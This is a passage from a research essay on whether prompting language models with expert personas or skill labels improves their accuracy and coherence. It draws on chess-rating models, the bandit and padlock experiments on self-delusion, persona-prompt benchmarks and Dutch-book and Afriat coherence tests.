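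Jiao and colleagues also trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, and these were about 96% accurate at every rating. So the network still represents a threat when it predicts a player who overlooks it, much as Yudkowsky's actress plays a man's mistakes without sharing them. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a move, on the best moves the network already found at its highest rating. This raised its accuracy for the lowest ratings from 14% to 83% on new positions. The network therefore already had most of the information it needed to choose the better move, but did not use it when simulating a weak player.

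Rating labels also offer a way to ask for a player who doesn't exist. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* describes a 2024 model called Allie that represents a rating as a blend of a "weak" vector and a "strong" one, which stand for 500 and 3000. Maia-3, the subject of *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), uses the same method with a scale that runs to 5000:

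$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

Here $k$ is the rating and $e_k$ is the vector that the network receives. No human has a rating near 5000, but the formula still gives an input for it, further along the same line as the inputs for ratings in the data. Play may not keep improving along that line. Karvonen's result for the standard start suggests that the network's own ability may limit its play before the rating input does.

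### Actions mistaken for evidence

In chess, both players can see the whole board, but in many other tasks an expert acts on information that is missing from the training data. Imitating the expert can then go wrong even if the predictor is perfect. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so the records show the expert opening each box half of the time and always finding the prize. A model trained on these records without the expert's information picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is one half.

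For the expert's choices, that prediction is correct, because the choice reveals what the expert knew. The model's own choice reveals nothing. Ortega and colleagues call the error an auto-suggestive delusion, and they express the remedy in the notation of causal inference. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows it. A predictor watching the expert should use

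$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

while a system that chose the action itself should use

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second formula leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the evidence that the choice would have provided if the expert had made it.

In another example, an expert plays five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is best, rather than any given other machine, by three. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice also multiplies those odds by six, so they double even though it lost.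 Ortega and colleagues show three runs of this model, each twenty rounds long, and two of them settled on a wrong machine. With the second formula, all three runs ended up mostly on the best one.

Asking for a better expert would make this worse. If the expert picked the best machine 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5%, a losing play would make the model twelve times as confident in its choice.

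*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from text. A model has too little information to identify who wrote a research paper, and it guesses "Maxwell". The people who wrote its training data usually named an author because they knew who it was, so the model treats the name in its context as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and continues accordingly. The resulting text is coherent but wrong, because every later sentence agrees with the mistaken guess. The same updating makes a sampled document as consistent as one written by a single author. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the context contains most of what the expert knew.

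### Asking for an outcome instead of an author

In outcome conditioning, the prompt specifies a good outcome instead of describing the author, and the model predicts what led to it. A Decision Transformer works this way. It learns from records of play that include the reward, and when it plays, its input specifies a high reward.

Ortega and colleagues object that the user chose the outcome, so, like the model's own actions, it isn't evidence about the world. Suppose someone asks a model what a farmer planted in a year with a record harvest. The model will reasonably infer that it rained a lot and name a crop that needs rain. But putting a record harvest in the prompt doesn't make it rain, and a farmer who plants that crop in a dry year will lose it.

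Douglas and colleagues describe a second failure, which occurs even when nothing about the world is hidden. Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half of the time, and any other sequence loses. The best strategy is therefore to play three diamonds. Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. A random player who starts with a diamond has a one in four chance of playing two more, so among the winners

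$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

A model conditioned on winning starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it starts with a diamond, it always plays two more, because no other continuation wins. Starting with a diamond would therefore guarantee a win, but the model chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. Greedy selection makes it worse by always starting with a heart, which wins half the games, compared with two thirds under sampling.

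Including some experts in the data does not necessarily solve this. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 players always play three diamonds, and that nothing in the data identifies them. Then 550 players start with a diamond: all the experts and half of the other 900. About 212 of them (39%) win, compared with 50% of the players who start with a heart, so a diamond still looks like the worse start. Conditioning on a win raises the share of experts only from 10% to 23%, because most of the winners were just lucky.

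| Condition | First card is a diamond | Wins when sampling | Wins with greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 100% |
| "This player won" | 49% | 74% | 50% |
| "This player is an expert" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With greedy selection, the model does better without any condition than when conditioned on the player having won. The random players' choices cancel out, so the experts' choices make a diamond the most likely pick each time, as in the majority vote of Zhang and colleagues. This works only if the other players have no preference. If 60% of them started with a heart, a diamond would come first only 46% of the time, and the unconditioned model would start with a heart too.

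A reliable author label avoids the problem because it also helps predict the later moves. An expert who starts with a diamond will play two more, so the model should not predict a bad ending. The label does not have to be fully reliable, since greedy selection would still play three diamonds if half of the players labelled as experts were choosing at random.

### Retraining on the model's own games

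Without such a label, developers can let the model play, keep the games it wins and train it on those. In the original card game, the first conditioned model starts with a diamond one third of the time and wins whenever it does. It starts with a heart two thirds of the time and wins half of those games, so half of its wins start with a diamond. Repeating the procedure raises that share to 2/3 and then 4/5. The odds of a diamond double each time because, once the later cards are right, a diamond wins twice as often as a heart. Douglas and colleagues prove that this repeated retraining approaches an optimal strategy, provided the original players take every possible action at least some of the time. The proof covers games with finitely many states and a fixed length.

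Douglas and colleagues also tested retraining as a fix for the first failure, using a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the switch settings in its code stayed the same in every game, and five changed. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so anyone who saw them set the last five switches could expect the lock to open. A small transformer trained on their games also predicted that the lock would open after it had set the switches itself. They measured this overconfidence as a distance between the model's predictions and the true probabilities. The distance was 1.39, the same as for a model that gives 100% probability to something that happens a quarter of the time. After they trained the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked, the distance fell to 0.18.

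The model's rate of opening the lock barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. It now predicted its failures better, but it still had no information about the last five switches. Training on expert games did help, since a model trained on random attempts opened the lock only 0.05% of the time.

This method depends on feedback from a real lock. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on its own text without such feedback will confirm its delusions. If a model is retrained on the authors it invents for research papers and nobody marks the wrong ones, it will become more confident that they are right.

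Douglas and colleagues studied the second failure in tic-tac-toe. They trained a model on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning and had it play against an opponent who moved at random. When the model went first, it scored 0.71 on average, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. After two rounds of training on its own games, this rose to 0.83, still well below what perfect play would achieve against such an opponent. When the model went second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it was retrained only on games in which it had gone first.

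But their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily. It went from 4.48 to 4.05 to 4.63 for the first player, and from 6.06 to 5.20 to 5.68 for the second. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit of many rounds, but it does mean that the model played better without becoming more coherent in the paper's sense.

That sense is a technical one. Douglas and colleagues define the incoherence of a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, as

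$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_{s} D_{KL}\big(p_\pi(a \mid s, \text{win}) \,\|\, \pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The formula compares what the model does when conditioned on winning with what it does otherwise. A player who always wins has an incoherence of zero, and so does one whose actions make no difference to the result. Neither fact rules out contradictory statements, Dutch books or circular preferences like the one that arose from Ida, Jon and Kim. The tic-tac-toe results are therefore not evidence about coherence in the ordinary sense.

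### From games to language

A chess rating is an unusually reliable author label because it summarizes the results of many games, whereas a writer can claim expertise without having it. Maia-2's success with ratings therefore shows that a network can use a reliable label, but not how well the word "expert" works in a prompt.

Low temperature seems to help with language too. Zhang and colleagues tested several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models did better at lower temperatures. The study did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from a majority vote among writers or just from the models making fewer random errors. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

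Douglas and colleagues had not yet tested for the two failures in full-scale language models. They suggest that post-training may reduce both, since it often trains a model on its own outputs. The padlock result implies that such training would make a model better at recognizing what it doesn't know but would not give it the missing knowledge.

Missing knowledge is also the respect in which chess differs most from writing. A doctor's letter draws on an examination, a news report on phone calls and a scientific paper on months of laboratory work, most of which never appears in the text. A model conditioned on such an author can pick up the author's confidence without the evidence that justified it. Including the examination results or laboratory data in the prompt can reduce this problem, but an expert label alone can't supply them.

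## Expert prompts tested on questions with known answers

Researchers call an instruction such as "You are an expert in biology" a persona prompt. It is the simplest way to ask a model to write as an expert. Researchers can easily test it by putting it before questions with known answers and checking whether the model gets more of them right.

### Early hopes

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported a large benefit in *ExpertPrompting*. They had GPT-3.5 write a description of a suitable expert for each of 52,000 instructions and then answer the instruction with that description in the prompt. For "Describe the structure of an atom", it wrote a long paragraph about a physicist who specializes in atomic structure. When GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones, it preferred the expert version 48.5% of the time and the ordinary version 23%.

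But GPT-4 judged the answers without an answer key, and the expert answers were longer, averaging 138 words against 108. Model judges tend to favour long answers whether or not they are better, although Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a possible sign of thoroughness. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) later tried the technique on reasoning tests with known answers. Accuracy rose by 1% on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

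Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*) tested Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot model, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Each prompt asked which answer the model would choose if it were, for example, a high school computer science expert. The model scored highest as an expert in the exam's subject, and higher as an expert in a related subject than in an unrelated one. But every prompt named some persona, even if only "average person", so the results don't show how the model would have done without one. The gap may exist only because unrelated personas, such as a historian on a computer science exam, made the model worse.

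In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) added the missing comparison by giving nine models 2,410 MMLU questions both without a role and with each of 162 roles, which ranged from lawyer and software engineer to mother and stranger. None of the roles did significantly better than the prompt without a role. Most made no significant difference, and some made the answers worse. Roles from the question's field did better than roles from other fields, as in the study by Salewski and colleagues, but only by about 0.4 percentage points. Telling a model that it was talking to a lawyer worked slightly better than telling it that it was a lawyer.

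Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question after seeing the answers would raise accuracy considerably. Such a gain could arise by chance. If roles changed the answers at random, a question that the model gets right one time in ten would almost certainly be answered correctly under at least one of 162 roles. A better test is to pick the role in advance. Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers to do this, but most of their selection methods were barely better than choosing a role at random.

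### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, asked what a persona prompt ought to do before measuring what it does. They set three requirements:

1. An expert in the field of the task should do at least as well as the model with no persona.
2. Irrelevant details, such as the persona's name, should make no difference.
3. Better-qualified personas should do better than less qualified ones.

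They tested nine post-trained models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. The tasks contain 21,575 questions, and the models answered with greedy selection.

The models usually met the first requirement, with no significant harm in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. This requirement is easy to meet, because an expert persona that changes nothing also passes. Llama-3.1-70B had one of the best results, improving on 37% of the tasks with one kind of expert and getting worse on none. When Gemma-2-27B played very specialized experts, it did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on half as many. Expert personas tended to help with history and to hurt in physics and engineering.

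Some of these experts had one label for the whole task, such as "expert in math". Others had a label that another model wrote for each question, such as an expert in the properties of the ceiling function. On average, only the more specialized of the question-specific labels produced a significant gain. Such a label also names the question's topic, so it may work as a hint about the method rather than as evidence about the author.

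Models failed the second requirement much more often. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the model one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours and recorded the worst result from each group. The effect was significant in 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, and usually negative. Larger models were no more robust. In the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Chance alone will always make the worst of twelve names look somewhat bad, but it would not produce a drop that large.

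A favourite colour should not matter if the model only uses the prompt to estimate the author's skill, because skilled people like green about as often as unskilled people do. But it may also be evidence about the kind of document. Few exam papers begin by stating anyone's favourite colour, so the model may be predicting a kind of text in which correct answers are less common. Whatever the reason, if mentioning a colour can lower the score by many points, a gain of one or two points from the word "expert" may have nothing to do with expertise. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) includes 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as controls, and the differences among them show how much wording alone can change the score.

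On the third requirement, the average effects went in the expected direction but were small. Each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, each step closer to the task's field by 0.2, and each step from broad to narrow expertise by 0.8. In most tasks, experts in the right field, a related field and the wrong field did about equally well.

### Better style and worse answers

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, think that earlier studies disagreed because they measured different things. They wrote personas of three lengths and tested them on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a judge model scores from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the MT-Bench score in five of eight categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning, science and extracting information from text. Extraction gained the most, at 0.65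 points. Scores fell in mathematics, the humanities and coding, and coding lost 0.65 points. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest.

In one example, Mistral-7B had to find the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a persona, it answered 35/36, which is correct because only a double one totals less than 3. With a mathematician persona, it wrongly counted nine outcomes below 3.

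The five-out-of-eight pattern doesn't hold for every model. With matched experts, Mistral-7B lost points in all eight categories. The study's full comparison also includes the average result over all twelve of its personas, whether or not they fit the task:

| Model | MT-Bench: none | MT-Bench: average persona | MT-Bench: matched expert | MMLU: none | MMLU: average persona | MMLU: matched expert |
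|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.61 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.36 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.42 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

The matched expert always performs close to the average persona, and it is worse about as often as it is better. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from having any persona in the prompt, and little from which persona it is. This is evidence against the idea that the label makes the model simulate a particular kind of author. Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the last two models, which were trained on long chains of reasoning. Any persona helped these models with reasoning, coding and science questions, perhaps just because it made the prompt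 longer.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. Some losses may instead occur because the model stops giving answers in the format the test expects. With a matched expert persona, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, and failing to recall facts would hardly take it below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. All the models in the table are small, and the losses could differ in larger ones.

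In a study of open-ended questions, most of the change was again in style. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 questions for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each of them under four conditions: no role, a general expert instruction, a detailed role that a program chose by its similarity to the question, and a detailed role that a second model chose from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without knowing which condition they came from. Four of those qualities, with the average over all six, were:

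| Condition | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Role chosen by similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 | 4.35 |
| Role chosen by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The averages are nearly equal because the gains in depth and the losses in clarity cancel out. The detailed roles also produced longer answers, with more caveats and technical terms. When the user wanted advice, for instance about chest pain, the role chosen by a model did slightly better than no role, and the role chosen by similarity did slightly worse. When the user wanted an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation, no role did best. Accuracy did not improve in any condition. (It is the judge's opinion of accuracy, since these questions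 have no answer key.)

### Why the label adds so little

Post-training may already have led a chatbot to write like a competent author. Suppose it has given competent authors 98% of the weight, or odds of 49 to 1. A cue that is 20 times as common among competent authors as among others raises the odds to 980 to 1, or 99.9% of the weight. In a base model where competent authors start with 2%, the same cue would raise their weight to 29%, as in the earlier example. An expert label may therefore be useful in principle but have almost no effect in a chatbot.

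This explanation fits the many null results, but it does not explain why accuracy sometimes falls. One possible reason is that an expert prompt changes the model's style without adding to its knowledge. Training text contains many examples of how doctors write, so a model can imitate their caution and vocabulary whether or not it knows the answer. A label cannot supply knowledge the network lacks, just as Karvonen's skill vector could barely improve a chess network that was already playing about as well as it could. The answer then gets longer and more technical, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

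A bare claim of expertise is also poor evidence of it, because anyone can make one. But models do distinguish between levels of expertise when these are evidence about the answer. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested this by adding a person's endorsement of one of the answer options to the prompt. On a set of medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 54% right without an endorsement. Its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points when a board-certified physician endorsed the correct answer and fell by 36 when the physician endorsed a wrong one. A first-year medical student's endorsement made almost no difference in either case.

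So a failure to understand what a physician is doesn't explain the model's weak response to "You are a physician." A physician's endorsement contains an answer, and the physician's rank indicates how far to trust it. A persona prompt gives only the rank, so the model has to come up with an answer from what it already knows.

### Personas that lower performance

If the model already puts most of its weight on competent authors, cues of incompetence should have much more effect than cues of skill. In the same example, a cue that is 20 times as common among incompetent authors as among competent ones lowers the odds of a competent author from 49:1 to 2.45:1. This reduces the weight on competent authors from 98% to 71%. The expert cue could add only about two percentage points.

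Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, found an asymmetry of this kind. They asked models to solve school mathematics problems as a middle school student who was either weak or strong at the subject. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs of 100 problems:

| Model | No persona | Weak student | Strong student |
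|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 97.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

On average, prompting models to answer as a weak student lowered their accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, while prompting them to answer as a strong student raised it by 0.7. The gain was small partly because a model that already gets 99% right can gain at most one point. But Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo could have gained more than 20 points and gained only two or three. Senthil Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models tend to perform well by default, so the strong-student prompt tells them to do what they would do anyway.

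The drops are weaker evidence about simulated authors than they seem. The prompt for the weak student listed typical difficulties, such as careless addition and counting on fingers, and told the model to make realistic mistakes. A model can always follow an instruction to make mistakes, but it can't always follow one to make none. When the researchers first tried a single sentence that only described the student as above or below average, the outputs were identical, so the label alone had no effect in either direction.

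Even with the full description, some models did not play a weak student very well. They made a mistake, then corrected it before giving the final answer. o1 did this so reliably that it lost no accuracy, although a judge model rated its weak and strong students as clearly different in style. But when the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check whether its answer suited the weak student and to revise it, its accuracy fell from 74% to 27%.

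Salewski and colleagues used prompts that gave only an age and did not ask for mistakes. When Vicuna-13B repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts, it earned more as its persona's age rose from 2 to 20, with no significant change from 20 to 60. They also had ChatGPT describe car models so that an image classifier could recognize them. The classifier was right about 4% of the time with a two-year-old's descriptions and 55% of the time with a twenty-year-old's. These results fit the asymmetry better, since getting past childhood helped and further years made no significant difference. However, the car test mostly measures vocabulary, because a toddler could recognize a car perfectly and still give a description of little use.

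On exam questions, simply stating that the author has low ability seems to lower scores much less. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested six levels of education, from uneducated to graduate. Each step changed scores by 0.7 points on average, or about 3.5 points over the whole range, although the largest Llama and Gemma models followed the education level more closely than the others. The asymmetry is therefore large when a prompt describes incompetence in detail or asks for it, and modest when it only names a level. Karvonen found a similar asymmetry in chess games from the standard start, where subtracting the skill vector lowered performance far more than adding it raised performance.

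### Naming a source instead of a role

Naming a text's source can also imply an author. *According to* (2023) tested phrases that mention Wikipedia, including "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer." Adding this sentence lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 77.8% to 73.2% on one set of questions and from 32.9% to 30.2% on another. "Based on evidence from Wikipedia" left the first share almost unchanged, at 77.3%, and raised the second from 32.9% to 34.0%. In longer explanations, both phrases increased the overlap with Wikipedia's wording.

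With the expert editor prompt, the model therefore sounded more like Wikipedia but was right less often, so the prompt again changed its style more than its knowledge. Mentioning a source can still help, as the study's main prompt, which asks for an answer grounded in Wikipedia, improved the results of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 by 5% to 20%, depending on the task. That model had already learned to follow instructions, so it may have treated the prompt as a request to quote Wikipedia.

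A base model has had no such training, and for it a byline or the format of a document is more natural evidence than an order. Textbooks and journal articles rarely begin with "You are an expert". Text that does is likely to be a game, a job exercise or a collection of prompts for chatbots, and none of these guarantees a careful answer. A fairer test would put the same question into a textbook with an answer key, a signed review article and an anonymous forum thread, without any instruction. Lin, Hilton and Evans's Professor Smith prompt comes closer to this than most persona prompts do. It also helped far more than expert labels usually do, though its sample answers may explain part of that. (Developers can also attach source labels during pretraining, so that the model learns what each label predicts.)

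### What accuracy leaves open

Nearly all of these experiments used post-trained models, so their null results are weak evidence about how much an expert author would help a base model, which by default gives far more weight to careless writers. The results do count against the common advice to start a chatbot prompt by telling the model it is an expert, at least for questions of fact.

The experiments also scored accuracy or general quality, and neither determines coherence. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions and 70% of their negated versions. It never contradicts itself if its mistakes fall on the same facts both times, but it contradicts itself on 60% of the facts if the mistakes never overlap. A persona that raised accuracy to 72% on both versions would lower that maximum to 56% and leave the minimum at zero. The persona could therefore make the model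 much more or much less consistent, and an accuracy score would not show which. Only a few studies have measured consistency under personas directly.

Some methods for improving accuracy may even reduce coherence. Xu and colleagues wrote a new expert for every instruction, and the specialized labels that helped most in *Principled Personas* also differed for each question. Even if the model simulated each expert perfectly, its answers would come from thousands of authors who may disagree.

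## Tests of consistency: simulated ordinary people and assigned personas

According to the ceiling argument, a pretrained predictor's text should be no more coherent than the people it imitates. Researchers can test this by asking a model to predict what ordinary people will do, without naming any expert, and comparing its predictions with what people did. If the argument is right, the predicted behavior should be at least as erratic as the real behavior.

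Choices between gambles suit such a test. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the gamble has an expected value of $6 and the certain option $5. A person who always takes the higher expected value cannot have circular preferences, because if A has a higher expected value than B, and B has a higher one than C, then A also has a higher one than C.

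### Predicting ordinary people's gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu and colleagues used 9,831 choices between gambles from an existing dataset. At least 15 people had faced each one. The researchers asked models which gamble a person would choose, and the models either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first. These are the correlations of the predictions with the option that had the higher expected value, and with what people really chose:

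| Model | Expected value: at once | Expected value: with reasoning | Real choices: at once | Real choices: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's own choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected value. With written reasoning, GPT-4o therefore predicted people who maximize expected value almost all the time. It did much the same when the prompt told it to make the choice itself (0.93). (One appendix table gives about 0.54 instead of 0.94, but its entries nearly repeat those for agreement with real choices, so this is probably a misprint.)

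That counts against the ceiling argument, but less than you might think from the gap between 0.48 and 0.94, because 0.48 doesn't measure how incoherent people are. Someone who always prefers a certain $5 to a 60% chance of $10 isn't maximizing expected value, but may be perfectly consistent about avoiding risk. The dataset also pools many people, who could each be consistent and still differ in taste, like Ida, Jon and Kim.

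The models also gave the same answer every time when they reasoned first. If 60% of people prefer a gamble, a good predictor that always gives the more likely answer makes the preference look unanimous, just as greedy selection removed the scattered blunders of weak chess players. This probably explains why reasoning increased the squared errors of three of the four models in the table, even though their correlations with real choices rose. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because when Liu and colleagues asked for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, GPT-4o's answers still had a correlation of 0.85 with expected value.

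A more serious problem is that the prompt described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". That goal naturally leads a model to calculate expected values, so the prompt nearly states the rule. Still, in a smaller follow-up with GPT-4o, replacing the person with a monkey lowered the correlation with expected value to 0.87, while changing the person's age and gender left it at about 0.97. The choices GPT-4o predicted for the monkey also correlated more strongly with real people's choices (0.63) than those it predicted for the human profiles (at most 0.55). So GPT-4o could predict a less rational chooser, but it didn't do so when the prompt mentioned a person.

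Without written reasoning, the models' choices were further from expected value than people's, but the models weren't imitating human mistakes. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4 Turbo's quick answers. Under the best-fitting theory, the model mostly took probabilities at face value but ignored them completely in a minority of cases. The same theory, fitted to people, shows them distorting probabilities instead. Like the unusual wrong answers in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, these errors set a limit on coherence that comes from the network rather than the authors it imitates.

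A second experiment suggests why a predictor might describe people as more rational than they are. It used 47 choices between bags of candy of different colours. Given two of these choices, a language model had to decide which more strongly suggested that the chooser liked a certain colour. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking of the 47 choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with that of a mathematical model that assumes rational choosers. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with the mathematical model's. People explain each other's choices as if everyone were rational, even though their own choices are less so.

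Training text contains much explanation and advice, but comparatively few records of what people did when offered a gamble. Liu and colleagues add that writers and editors remove mistakes before publication. A predictor could therefore be more coherent than people's behaviour without being more coherent than their writing. If so, there may still be a ceiling on its coherence, but a higher one than the ceiling argument assumes.

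Written reasoning may also serve as evidence about the author. Text that works through two gambles step by step usually comes from someone solving an exercise, and such people calculate expected values. But Liu and colleagues tested only post-trained models, whose developers may have rewarded such calculation directly. Their results show that a language model can predict more regular behavior than real people show, but not whether pretraining alone is enough to produce this.

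### Scoring coherence without right answers

Maximizing expected value is only one way to be coherent. Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* describes tests that accept any coherent set of beliefs or tastes and need no answer key. They rely on representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could have produced it. If a model's answers pass such a test, no further test of the same answers can show them irrational in that sense.

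For probabilities, the theorem is de Finetti's. A set of probabilities is safe from Dutch books exactly when it fits some probability distribution. To get a score from this, let $p(E_i)$ be the model's probability for event $E_i$, and let a bettor stake an amount $b_i$ on each event, with a negative amount for a bet against it. In outcome $\omega$, the bettor's profit is

$$\Pi(\omega) = \sum_i b_i \big(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p(E_i)\big)$$

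where $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. As in the tests by Andrews and Sarkar, the score is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, counting every stake as positive. It is zero if and only if the probabilities are coherent.

Suppose that in three separate sessions a model gives a 30% chance that a parliament passes a bill before July, a 25% chance that it passes the bill in July or later, and a 40% chance that it passes the bill at all. The 40% should have been 55%. The bettor divides the dollar equally, betting against each of the two dates and on the bill passing. These are the profits in cents:

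| What happens | Against "before July" | Against "July or later" | On "passes at all" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes before July | −23.3 | +8.3 | +20.0 | +5 |
| Passes in July or later | +10.0 | −25.0 | +20.0 | +5 |
| Never passes | +10.0 | +8.3 | −13.3 | +5 |

The bettor makes five cents whatever the parliament does, and no other division of the dollar guarantees more, so the score is 0.05. The score is also the size of the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, which changes each probability by five percentage points, to 25%, 20% and 45%.

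A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat provides a similar test for preferences. Suppose a model has $12 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys two apples and five pears. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, it buys five apples and two pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $9, so it seems to prefer each basket to the other. Assuming that more fruit is better, no fixed taste explains both purchases. A common score for such choices, the critical cost efficiency index, is 1 when a fixed taste explains them all. Here it is 9/12, or 0.75, because the contradiction disappears only if one ignores alternatives that would have saved less than a quarter of the money.

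Some models do very well by this measure. *Revealed Rationality* cites a study by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two options in four areas: risk, time, food and sharing with others. It averaged more than 0.997 in each, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Contradictions are fairly easy to avoid with only two goods and few different budgets, but people had the same advantage.

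However, Andrews cites Zhu and Griffiths (2024), who found systematic incoherence in the probability judgements of several model families, and Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, though fewer in models that used additional reasoning. GPT-3.5's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models in general can be no more consistent than humans. But it does not show that models are now coherent by default, since a model may pass a test of shopping decisions and still fail one of probability judgements.

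Such checks are most practical with forecasts. Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models for forecasts that have to agree with each other, such as the probabilities of an event and of its opposite. They found substantial inconsistencies, even in models that reason at length. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, so an author label that improved one quality might also improve the other. On factual questions, though, expert labels have seldom improved accuracy.

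Training can also make forecasts more consistent without a change of author. In a study by Chandak and colleagues (2025), reinforcement learning that rewarded good forecasts, but not consistency, reduced violations on the same tests. If a post-trained model gives coherent forecasts after a prompt calls it a superforecaster, the coherence may therefore come from its training rather than the role. Testing the role's effect requires asking the model the same questions without the role.

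### Adding a persona

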